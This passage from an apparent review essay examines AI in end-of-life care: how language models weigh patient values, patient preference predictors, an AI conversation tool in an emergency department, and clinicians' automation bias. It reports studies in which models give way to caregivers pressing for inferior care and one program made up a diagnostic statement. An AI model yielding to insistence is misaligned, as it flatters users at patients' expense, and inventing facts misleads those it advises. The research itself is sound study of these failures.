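| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Two of the four models started well below the middle of the scale, so the models did not share a bias towards aggressive treatment. In every trial with a stated preference, the model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values, and in nearly every trial it reported that they had influenced its recommendation. But the ratings often moved only a little, and sometimes not in the expected direction. A doctor therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it has considered what the patient wants.

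Basu describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but the paper's own index runs from 0.13 to 0.27, or 13% to 27%. The index is correct. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the largest possible change is 4 points, and changes of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of that. Basu probably divided the index by 4 a second time, which gives 3% to 7%.

Even 13% to 27% understates how responsive the models were, because no model could average anything near 100%. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only 1 point for a patient who wants gentler treatment and rise by 3 for one who wants more. If every opposite pair of statements pushed the rating to the two ends of the scale, the average change would be 2 points, wherever the model started. The models moved between a quarter and a little over half that far, and no sensible adviser would go to the extremes every time.

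How much the advice should change depends on the case, and two cases are too few to judge from. If the best advice for the chemotherapy patient was to find a primary care doctor, her views on quality of life should hardly affect it. Nobody checked the models' ratings against a clinician's judgment, and each model answered each version only once. Statements about quality or length of life, which matter most for Ruth, had one of the larger effects, about 1.1 points on average. Statements about wanting to take part in decisions had the smallest effect. That may be reasonable, since a patient can want a bigger say without wanting different treatment.

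Basu also tried revising GPT-5.2's instructions in six ways, using only the heart patient's case. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering made its ratings slightly less responsive to them. Asking it to score each treatment against several criteria and asking it to declare its own default leanings each raised the share of changes in the expected direction from four in eight to five in eight. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Basu took the measurements partly to supply data for proposed labels that would disclose a model's values.

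OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced their models from both studies, and Kimi K2 also has a successor, so patients are now less likely to encounter the versions tested. The results also show how easily priorities can differ between models, so a hospital that switches to a newer one should repeat the tests.

### Yielding to the person who is typing

An adviser can also respond too readily to preferences, including those of someone other than the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines advice to parents, pet owners and the adult children of older patients. The researchers wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines, a third for each type of caregiver, and gave each case a recommended course of action and an inferior one. Another language model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges, either asking neutral questions or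 pressing for the inferior option.

The models mostly began well. Five of the six that the researchers tested on all three kinds of case gave appropriate first answers to neutral questions at least 88% of the time, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, managed 74%. The table covers only cases with an appropriate first answer and gives the share in which the model had offered inappropriate care by the fifth exchange:

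| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wants the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the failures came after the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 had given way in 7.1% of cases at its first reply and in 42.0% after one more message. A test that stops at one reply, as Basu's did, would miss most of these failures.

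A language model judged which answers were inappropriate, probably too severely. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. In a matched set of these, pressure from the caregiver raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 percentage points in the trainees' ratings and by 47 points in the model's. The effect is therefore real, but the figures in the table may well be too high. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing, and real ones may not. All the companies whose models did best or worst here have since released newer ones, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was already available to serve as the judge.

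The finding most relevant to Martin comes from 112 of the cases about older adults, in which either the patient or an adult child could plausibly have been asking. A request for the inferior option raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when the patient made it and by 33.4 points when the child did, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the two requests shouldn't carry the same weight, because a patient with capacity has the right to refuse treatment, while an adult child's wishes matter mainly as evidence of what the parent would want, or because the child will be providing the care.

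The models seldom tried to find out whether a caregiver's request reflected the patient's wishes. When the caregiver pressed for the inferior option, the models asked about the patient's own preferences, or suggested checking them, in 12.6% of the replies that gave way and 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where they held firm. Suppose Martin's sister, after four nights without sleep, asks a chatbot whether she should tell the doctors to stop treatment. A chatbot that gives way to her may help her argue for stopping because she is exhausted, or for continuing because she is too frightened to let him go, without finding out what Martin wants.

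This does not contradict Basu's finding that stated values had only a modest effect. Basu's patients stated their values once, while the caregivers in the later study repeatedly asked for a particular treatment. The two studies also used different models. A model can give too little weight to a patient's goals and too much to insistence. Ruth needs an adviser that changes its recommendation when she says she puts comfort first, but still tells her the truth when she says for the third time that the drugs are bound to work.

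In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues tested an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences. When a caregiver pressed for the inferior option, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell by about 8 percentage points, to 32.4%. Claude Sonnet 5's fell more, from 56.7% to 42.1%, while Qwen 3 8B's fell by less than 4 points, to 77.2%. An instruction to ask what the patient would want might help more in a case like Martin's, though his sister doesn't know the answer.

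## Predicting or eliciting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Many relatives are in the same position as Martin's sister. They have to give a substituted judgment based on old conversations and what they know of the patient's character. They predict the patient's wishes correctly about 68% of the time, according to *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. Some ethicists think a program could do better. Others would rather use programs to ask people what they want while they can still answer.

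### How often relatives are right

Martin cannot confirm anyone's guess about his wishes, so researchers test how well surrogates predict the wishes of patients who can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the usual method. A patient reads about an imaginary situation, such as being in a coma and on a ventilator after a stroke, and says which treatments he would want. His surrogate separately predicts his answers. The 68% comes from 16 studies of this kind, which included 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. In more than 90% of the scenarios, the patient needed the treatment to stay alive.

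Agreement between surrogates and patients varied widely across the studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Talking beforehand seems to help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences with him were noticeably more accurate. A 1997 study of 60 pairs found the same for surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about his values with a researcher.

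Advocates of prediction software often describe surrogates as barely better than chance, which is too harsh if chance means a coin toss. A more demanding comparison is with giving the majority's answer for every patient. If 65% of people want resuscitation when their heart stops, someone who answers "yes" for everybody will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients. A surrogate who is right 68% of the time does only three points better. But answering "yes" for everybody is wrong for every patient who would refuse, and those are the patients it is most important to identify when making a substituted judgment.

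### A predictor based on similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a detailed plan for a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. If doctors entered a patient's details, the model might estimate that 70% of similar people would refuse long-term dialysis after severe brain damage.

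*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) summarises three possible uses that Rid and Wendler saw for such a figure. Doctors and relatives could discuss it. Doctors could treat it as a weak default, following it unless the surrogate objects. Or they could treat it as a strong default, departing from it only if there are compelling reasons to think the patient's values were different.

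A wrong prediction does little harm if it only informs a discussion, because Martin's sister can say that the figure doesn't sound like him. If the prediction were a strong default, the program would in effect decide for the 30% of patients who are unlike their peers, unless somebody had evidence about them, and Martin's sister has none. The rule for acting on a forecast of death applies here too. If letting a man die who wanted to live is four times as bad as treating one who would have refused, doctors should want a predicted chance of refusal above 80% before they stop treatment. They can't apply this rule if the program prints only "would refuse" without the probability.

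Patients seem fairly open to preference predictors. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites survey results in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants. Surrogates are more guarded, though 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, whatever the patient's preferences. Some also feared that the predictions would be biased against minorities, or that hospitals or insurers would use predictors to deny expensive care, a fear that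 the dispute over nH Predict makes hard to dismiss.

### The autonomy objection and the personalised predictor

The main philosophical objection to Rid and Wendler's predictor would stand even if it were very accurate. It runs roughly like this:

1. Substituted judgment is a way of respecting the patient as someone who used to run his own life.
2. Respecting him in that way means deciding for reasons that were his, or that he would at least accept.
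3. A population-based predictor decides from facts such as his age and schooling, which were not his reasons for anything.
4. So it fails to respect him, even when it gives the right answer.

Many people would presumably care more about getting the treatment they want than about how someone worked out what that was, but others would hate to have their survival depend on their sex and income. The philosopher Jakob Mainz objects that patients can have preferences about the method of prediction as well as the treatment. The obvious remedy is to ask people beforehand whether they would accept a predictor, but most of those who never wrote an advance directive will not have answered that question either.

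Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, partly to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a large language model, training it further on a smaller body of text so that its output comes to resemble that text. The text would be the patient's own, such as emails, blog posts and social media activity, along with his health records and, with permission, transcripts of his consultations. Answers he gave to questions about treatment while he was well would be better still. Relatives could add what they know. Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on, say, his shopping history.

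The finished model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how he would want others to make the decision (for instance, how much say his family should have), and how certain he would be about both. Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population-based predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 might predict from her writing that she would want it.

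Critics have also objected that no machine can appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that this would rule out many human surrogates. If Martin had told his sister last month that he would refuse dialysis, doctors would take her word for it even if she didn't know why he felt that way. This is a good reply, but she would be reporting what Martin said, while a P4 mostly infers what he would say. The comparison therefore fits best when the model has found a statement he actually made.

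The remaining disagreement is about what an advance directive is. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that a directive is an act of will, not only evidence of what someone prefers. By signing a refusal, Martin would have made a decision, much as he would by signing a contract, and even an accurate prediction that he would have signed can't replace that decision. The philosopher Marco Annoni makes the same objection to the P4, and its proponents largely accept it. They now say that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, with a deliberate choice at the top and evidence of the patient's values below it. That seems right, and it means that a predicted refusal should never have the force of a signed one. But it doesn't settle what Martin's doctors should do, because he never signed anything.

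### Whether a generated answer adds anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, makes the most direct attack on the personalised version. If Martin's emails and messages contain something that bears on the decision, his doctors and his sister should read it for themselves, and the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer based on what it learned about people in general, and nobody will be able to tell that the answer has nothing to do with him.

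Fine-tuning also removes the context of each remark, such as whether Martin was joking, whom he was writing to or how long ago it was. In Marchegiani's example, a woman belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she repeated its teaching in many messages. She recently told a close friend that she doubts it, but she still repeats it to her family because she fears their judgment. A model trained on all of this would probably reproduce the view she expressed more often. If it wrote in her style, as a P4 well might, the mistake would be more convincing and more upsetting to her family.

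Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a patient preference retriever. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, the source and a link, grouped by whether they favor or oppose treatment. The family and the doctors would then weigh them. Marchegiani acknowledges the risk to privacy. A search for Martin's views on ventilators might reveal an affair, and it would also expose his friends' side of the conversation. An outsider bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

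The retriever is the better design when a clear statement exists. Even Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) come close to describing one in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They imagine a P4 that justifies its prediction by citing a dated email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. A fine-tuned model could produce that citation even if the email did not exist, so someone would have to find the email to check.

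The dilemma is less convincing where the evidence is weak but plentiful. Suppose Martin's messages contain ten remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from a man who would refuse dialysis as from one who would accept it. No single remark would persuade anybody. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds of refusal by 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, which turns an even chance into 93%. Remarks by one man are never that independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, by combining many faint clues, a program could in principle provide evidence that a list of quotations cannot.

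However, the program needs data about other people to work out that a remark is 1.3 times as likely from one kind of person. Heidi Mertes, another critic, says that AI can offer only group-level inferences that pass for individual ones. She is right that a P4 must generalise, but so must everyone else. Marchegiani's own sample output lists signing up as an organ donor as a sign that a patient might not want life-sustaining treatment, and a remark about the importance of her faith as a sign that she might. Both inferences depend on assumptions about what such people usually want, and the first is doubtful, since many donors would want every effort made to save them.

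Other critics have raised more technical problems. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that small changes in a question's wording can change a language model's answer. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Rzepiński and colleagues note that people also express their wishes through gestures and tone of voice, which text leaves out. They also want certainty that a decision will match the patient's preferences. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept most of these as engineering problems. Developers can test many wordings and combine the answers, adjust the weight given to personal data, and add sound and video. Earp and colleagues reject the demand for certainty because no surrogate could meet it.

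Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the concern that if a P4 worked as well as its supporters hope, families and doctors might feel obliged to follow it, and could no longer rely on their own judgment of what was best for the patient. Better engineering would make this problem worse. Earp and colleagues answer that using a P4 would be optional, unless the patient had asked for it. But once a sister has read a prediction that her brother would want to stop treatment, she can't easily ignore it.

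### What the tests have found

Two of the P4's critics helped build the first working machine-learning predictor. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues used answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a large European survey of health and ageing. They trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three models predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, and the most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time.

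To judge that figure, we need to know how many people wanted resuscitation. The nearest available count comes from *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 1,469 people aged 58 or over from the same survey programme and found that 65.2% wanted it. If the share was similar among the 1,811, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The model would have given roughly 54 more correct answers in every 1,000.

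This improvement is real but small. It also matters which patients the model predicts correctly, because two models with the same accuracy could differ greatly in how many refusals they detect. The researchers conclude that such a predictor can improve surrogate decision-making, but their data don't show this, because no surrogate used the model to make a decision. A wife who sees its prediction might ignore it when it is right or defer to it when it is wrong.

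Experiments with language models have mostly tested easier or different tasks. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, invented 50 patients who had lost capacity and faced an urgent decision. They wrote five profiles of values for each patient, using rankings, questionnaires and short free-text accounts. The models then recommended for or against the treatment. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The free-text accounts produced the highest scores. The study tested whether a model can apply wishes that somebody has already written down, not whether it can discover them. Applying written wishes would be useful to the family of a patient with a long but vague directive.

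Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, came closer to that by giving GPT-4 a sample of choices between hypothetical treatments and having it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments, roughly as often as surrogates. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But the later *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the 70% as a result for average choices among people with similar preferences, and says it was still unclear whether such models could predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

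*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how a person would allocate a scarce kidney between patients. Giving the models 20 examples of that person's decisions produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to choose, so the examples contained useful information that the language models' predictions did not reflect. Allocating a kidney differs greatly from deciding about one's own ventilator, but hospitals should not assume that pasting a patient's past choices into a chatbot will personalise its answer.

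Supporters of the P4 put more hope in interviews. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of about 85% in medical decisions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in that study is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people give the same answer 80% of the time, the model would be right 68% of the time, the same as surrogates.

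Marchegiani adds that those models had the interview in their input when they answered, whereas a P4 would have learned from its material through fine-tuning, which she expects to be less accurate. She also thinks years of messages would not fit into a model's input. A program could instead retrieve the most relevant messages and reason from them, with the originals attached. This would combine her proposal with the P4 and looks more promising than either alone.

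### Mistaken beliefs and answers nobody can check

All these tests treat people's stated wishes as the right answer, but those wishes may depend on mistaken beliefs. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive resuscitation outside hospital survive to go home. Meier and colleagues asked people to estimate that chance by choosing one of four ranges, and only 9.3% chose the correct one, 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation for themselves, after adjustment for age, health, education and other differences.

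This association doesn't prove that the false belief causes the wish, since people who dislike the idea of resuscitation may have read more about it. However, in earlier studies that told patients the odds before asking them, most declined resuscitation. The survey question also offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some people may have said yes because refusing sounded like abandonment.

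A predictor trained on such answers would learn the mistake along with the values. It might correctly predict that Martin would have said yes, even though he wanted a good chance of going home and would have said no had he known the odds. A doctor can correct for this by explaining the odds to Martin's sister and asking her what he would have thought of them. Researchers could correct a predictor in a similar way by telling people the odds before they answer, or by asking which outcomes they could accept instead of which treatments they want.

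The P4's supporters agree that it should match a patient's deeper values rather than every choice he would have made. For example, a man who refused a drip because he was terrified of needles should still be given one when he is unconscious. This is sensible, but it makes accuracy harder to define. If a model disagrees with a patient's stated choice because it predicts his values more accurately, it could be marked wrong.

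The other limit, which has no technical fix, is that nobody can ask Martin whether a prediction was right. Even if he recovers, what he went through may have changed his view. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing the predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover. That would be a better test than a survey of healthy pensioners, though it would still miss people who collapse without warning.

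The people in these studies may also differ from those who need a predictor, since they were well enough to fill in a questionnaire and willing to think about dying. A prediction would add most for a patient with no directive, no close family and few messages, but a P4 would also have the least data about such a patient. In that case it would amount to a population-based predictor and should be labelled as one.

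### Asking people while they can answer

A statement made while the patient can still speak avoids many of these problems, and software may help more people to make one. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a program called ED GOAL-AI in an American emergency department. About three-quarters of older Americans visit an emergency department in their last six months of life, but the doctors there rarely have time for a long talk. The program speaks to patients through a tablet and asks five questions, which cover what a good day looks like, how they understand their illness, what matters most to them in future care, whether they have told the people close to them what care they would accept, and what would be most important if time became short.

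The researchers built the system from a fairly small language model and ran it on the hospital's own equipment to keep the conversations private. They trained it on 500 artificial conversations modelled on real ones and instructed it not to give diagnoses, prognoses or treatment advice.

Fifty-five patients, with an average age of 74, tried the program, and 49 finished the conversation, which typically took four to five minutes. Fifty-two rated it completely respectful. On a five-point scale of feeling heard and understood, patients gave the program an average of 4.25 and their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 55 people could easily miss a modest difference.

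Some of the failures were serious. In one conversation the program made up a diagnostic statement, in two it kept repeating a question, and when patients became tearful it sometimes said "I completely understand", a phrase that clinicians learn to avoid. The technical faults all occurred in the first 23 conversations. The researchers traced them to how the program stored the conversation so far, and saw none after they fixed the problem. Only 32 conversations followed the fix, so the true rate of such faults could still be as high as 9%.

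The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's care. Most participants (35 of the 55) qualified by being at least 70 and didn't have to be seriously ill. All of them had to be able to consent, so Martin could not have taken part if he reached the hospital gasping and confused, though he might have managed five questions an hour earlier.

For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in Singapore in which 15 people aged 40 or over trained a program called ACPAgent to stand in for them by telling it their preferences. The program then made resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives arguing at the bedside. Participants agreed with 86.7% of its decisions.

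That is far higher than the 68% for surrogates, but the two figures measure different things. The program had just been given its users' preferences, whereas a surrogate may be relying on a remark from years ago. Some of the scenarios were probably also easy to predict. A simple rule, such as resuscitating after the infection but not in the last weeks of life, might have matched many participants' choices without any training. The range of uses people imagined for such a program may be the more useful finding. Some wanted help thinking through the choices or learning about them, while others wanted a legal proxy, or a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve.

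Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into tools of this kind as into prediction, because the tools produce a deliberate choice instead of a guess. Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals have promoted advance directives for decades without persuading most people to write one, and that the benefits of planning are disputed. Both are right about the evidence, but the two approaches can serve different patients. A five-minute conversation is valuable even if nobody builds a good predictor, and its transcript would be better material for a P4 than a thousand social media posts. Encouraging people to plan will still not reach everyone. S was 26 when she collapsed, and few people that age have thought about tube feeding.

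Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style propose a way to combine the two approaches. A P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, and the person would then correct and approve it. Every correction would show where the model was wrong, which nobody can find out once the patient is unconscious, and the approved document would be the person's own decision. But people tend to accept a draft that looks finished, so a tool like this should collect their views before showing its predictions.

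### Use in hospitals

As of late 2026, no hospital is known to use a preference predictor in real decisions. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues wrote in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) that no hospital or clinic had adopted one in the 18 years since the first proposal. In April 2026 the P4's proponents had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design. The National University of Singapore's medical school is developing an early prototype into a proof of concept, partly for older people who live alone. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement for this prototype, the same figure as in the ACPAgent workshops.

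Ferrario and colleagues blame the design more than the accuracy or the ethics. In their view, developers have been building electronic copies of advance directives, which give a few general preferences and leave out the setting, the timing and the people involved. Martin's doctors face a series of questions about life-sustaining treatment. On the first day they need to know whether he would accept a ventilator for a week, and on the fourth whether he would accept dialysis with an uncertain chance of recovery. In the third week they may need to know how much disability he could live with. By then his sister will have remembered things that nobody asked her about on the night he arrived.

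## Human oversight and responsibility for the decision

Even with a perfect preference predictor, someone would have to decide about Martin's dialysis. Developers, hospitals and insurers usually say that a clinician will decide and that the program only advises. UnitedHealth has said this about nH Predict, and Di Nucci made the same point about Watson for Oncology.

The answer is good if the clinician can tell good advice from bad, has the time and authority to reject bad advice, and knows what the patient wants. Researchers have mostly tested whether clinicians can spot bad advice. Time, authority and knowledge of the patient matter at least as much to Ruth and Martin.

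### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that reviews this research, separates errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss something the program did not flag. An oncologist could make the first kind of error by following a recommendation for useless chemotherapy, and the second by never asking an unflagged patient about her breathlessness.

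Researchers still cite two experiments from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts the other experiment, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

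Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice on each. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the other, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

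Physicians can make mistakes of this kind and still do better with advice than without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

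Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and physicians who had been right abandoned their answer in 35.4% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Suppose the program is right in a share *a* of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. The advice then does more good than harm if

0.292 × 0.643 × *a* > 0.708 × 0.354 × (1 − *a*)

where 0.292 and 0.708 are the shares of questions the physicians got wrong and right on their own. This holds when *a* is above about 57%, so a program can be less accurate than the doctors and still help them, as long as they stay this selective.

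Physicians may be less selective about which advice they accept when a citation seems to support it. When the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that looked well supported may have been more plausible to begin with. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than a quarter of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. They changed their answer to match the program's in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong.

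Results from intensive care, the setting closest to Martin's situation, are somewhat better. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 physicians treat a mannequin with sepsis in a simulated ward. The physicians chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine, then saw the system's recommendation and said whether they would stop it from giving those doses automatically. They stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Including those who asked for a senior opinion, 92% stopped or escalated the unsafe advice.

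If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would stop about 42 of them and let 8 through. They would also stop about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation can be reasonable, because more than one dose can be acceptable, but stopping so many would lose much of the benefit of a program whose advice was usually better than the doctors' own. The unsafe doses in the experiment were also extreme, and the physicians had no time limit, so a slightly wrong dose would be harder to catch during a night shift.

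In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied subtler errors. Their program recommends the combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs with the lowest estimated risk of death. On old records of 6,928 patients, it looked better than the doctors overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases, with advice in one of three forms. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

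| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced a significant improvement over no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment next to it on the grid of doses, and those neighbouring choices were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away. One physician spent longer on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Even so, physicians chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided colleagues did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation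 was poor.

Human review can catch some errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who supervised the model usually noticed them, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. Showing doctors more information about the advice also helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half of the advice contained planted errors. Those who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, computed from three other models, scored 7.6 points higher. But the rating covers only whether an answer is correct, so it is of limited use to Ruth if the advice is correct and she doesn't want the treatment.

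### Forecasts and the doctor's own judgment

A forecast contains no instruction, so it should be the easiest kind of advice for doctors to combine with their own judgment. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 51 American oncologists and three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated life expectancy and said whether they would discuss future care and refer the patient to palliative care. They then saw a forecast, supposedly from a machine learning algorithm, and answered again.

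After the oncologists saw the forecast, the share of their estimates within a third of the benchmark figure rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. The researchers had randomised how the forecast was worded. Accuracy was 82.3% when it gave a range in months, but 56.8% when it gave only a comparison with the oncologists' other patients. But the oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations about planning and 0.7% of those about palliative care.

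The researchers built the forecast around the benchmark, so an oncologist could score well by repeating it. This makes the gain in accuracy less impressive, and it means the study can't show whether oncologists would reject a wrong forecast. Decisions about the sickest patient also had little room to improve, because 94% of oncologists already recommended palliative care. Only 43% recommended it for the healthiest patient, although guidelines support it for all three patients. But a forecast that she would live about three years gave oncologists no new reason to refer her.

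The Pennsylvania prompts, by contrast, changed what clinicians did without giving them survival estimates. The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that doctors may need a prompt to act more than they need better survival estimates.

A program can also include the doctor's opinion in its forecast. Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, asked emergency physicians whether they would be surprised if an older patient died within six months. They had answers for 3,479 patients, 13.3% of whom died in that time, and compared the answers with the forecasts of a program called GEST.

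The program did modestly better. Among 1,000 such patients, 133 would die, and either method could flag 111 of them. The doctors' answers would also flag about 427 survivors, and the program about 334. Adding the doctors' answers to the program barely changed its ranking of patients (the AUC went from 0.79 to 0.80), but it cut the average calibration error from about 4 percentage points to 1. Refitting the program's score to this hospital's patients might have achieved much the same improvement without the doctors' answers.

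Haimovich and colleagues suggest asking doctors only about patients with intermediate scores, possibly as few as 5%, which would save a good deal of work. On average, then, a doctor's estimate of survival adds little to a decent program's, although she may know something decisive about one patient that is not in the record. The stronger reason to involve her is that she can ask the patient what he wants, which the study did not examine.

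### Time, authority and knowledge of the patient

The right to overrule a program is of little use to staff who have no time to exercise it. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* describes units where staff must act within minutes while new readings keep arriving, which may leave little time to think about the patient's goals. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon them, their errors were larger.

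Doctors also differ in authority. Junior doctors in the simulated ward asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a hospital that relies on juniors to check a program needs someone senior for them to call. An actor playing the bedside nurse also urged the physicians to change their minds about unsafe advice. Almost all held firm, but two juniors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation then let it through.

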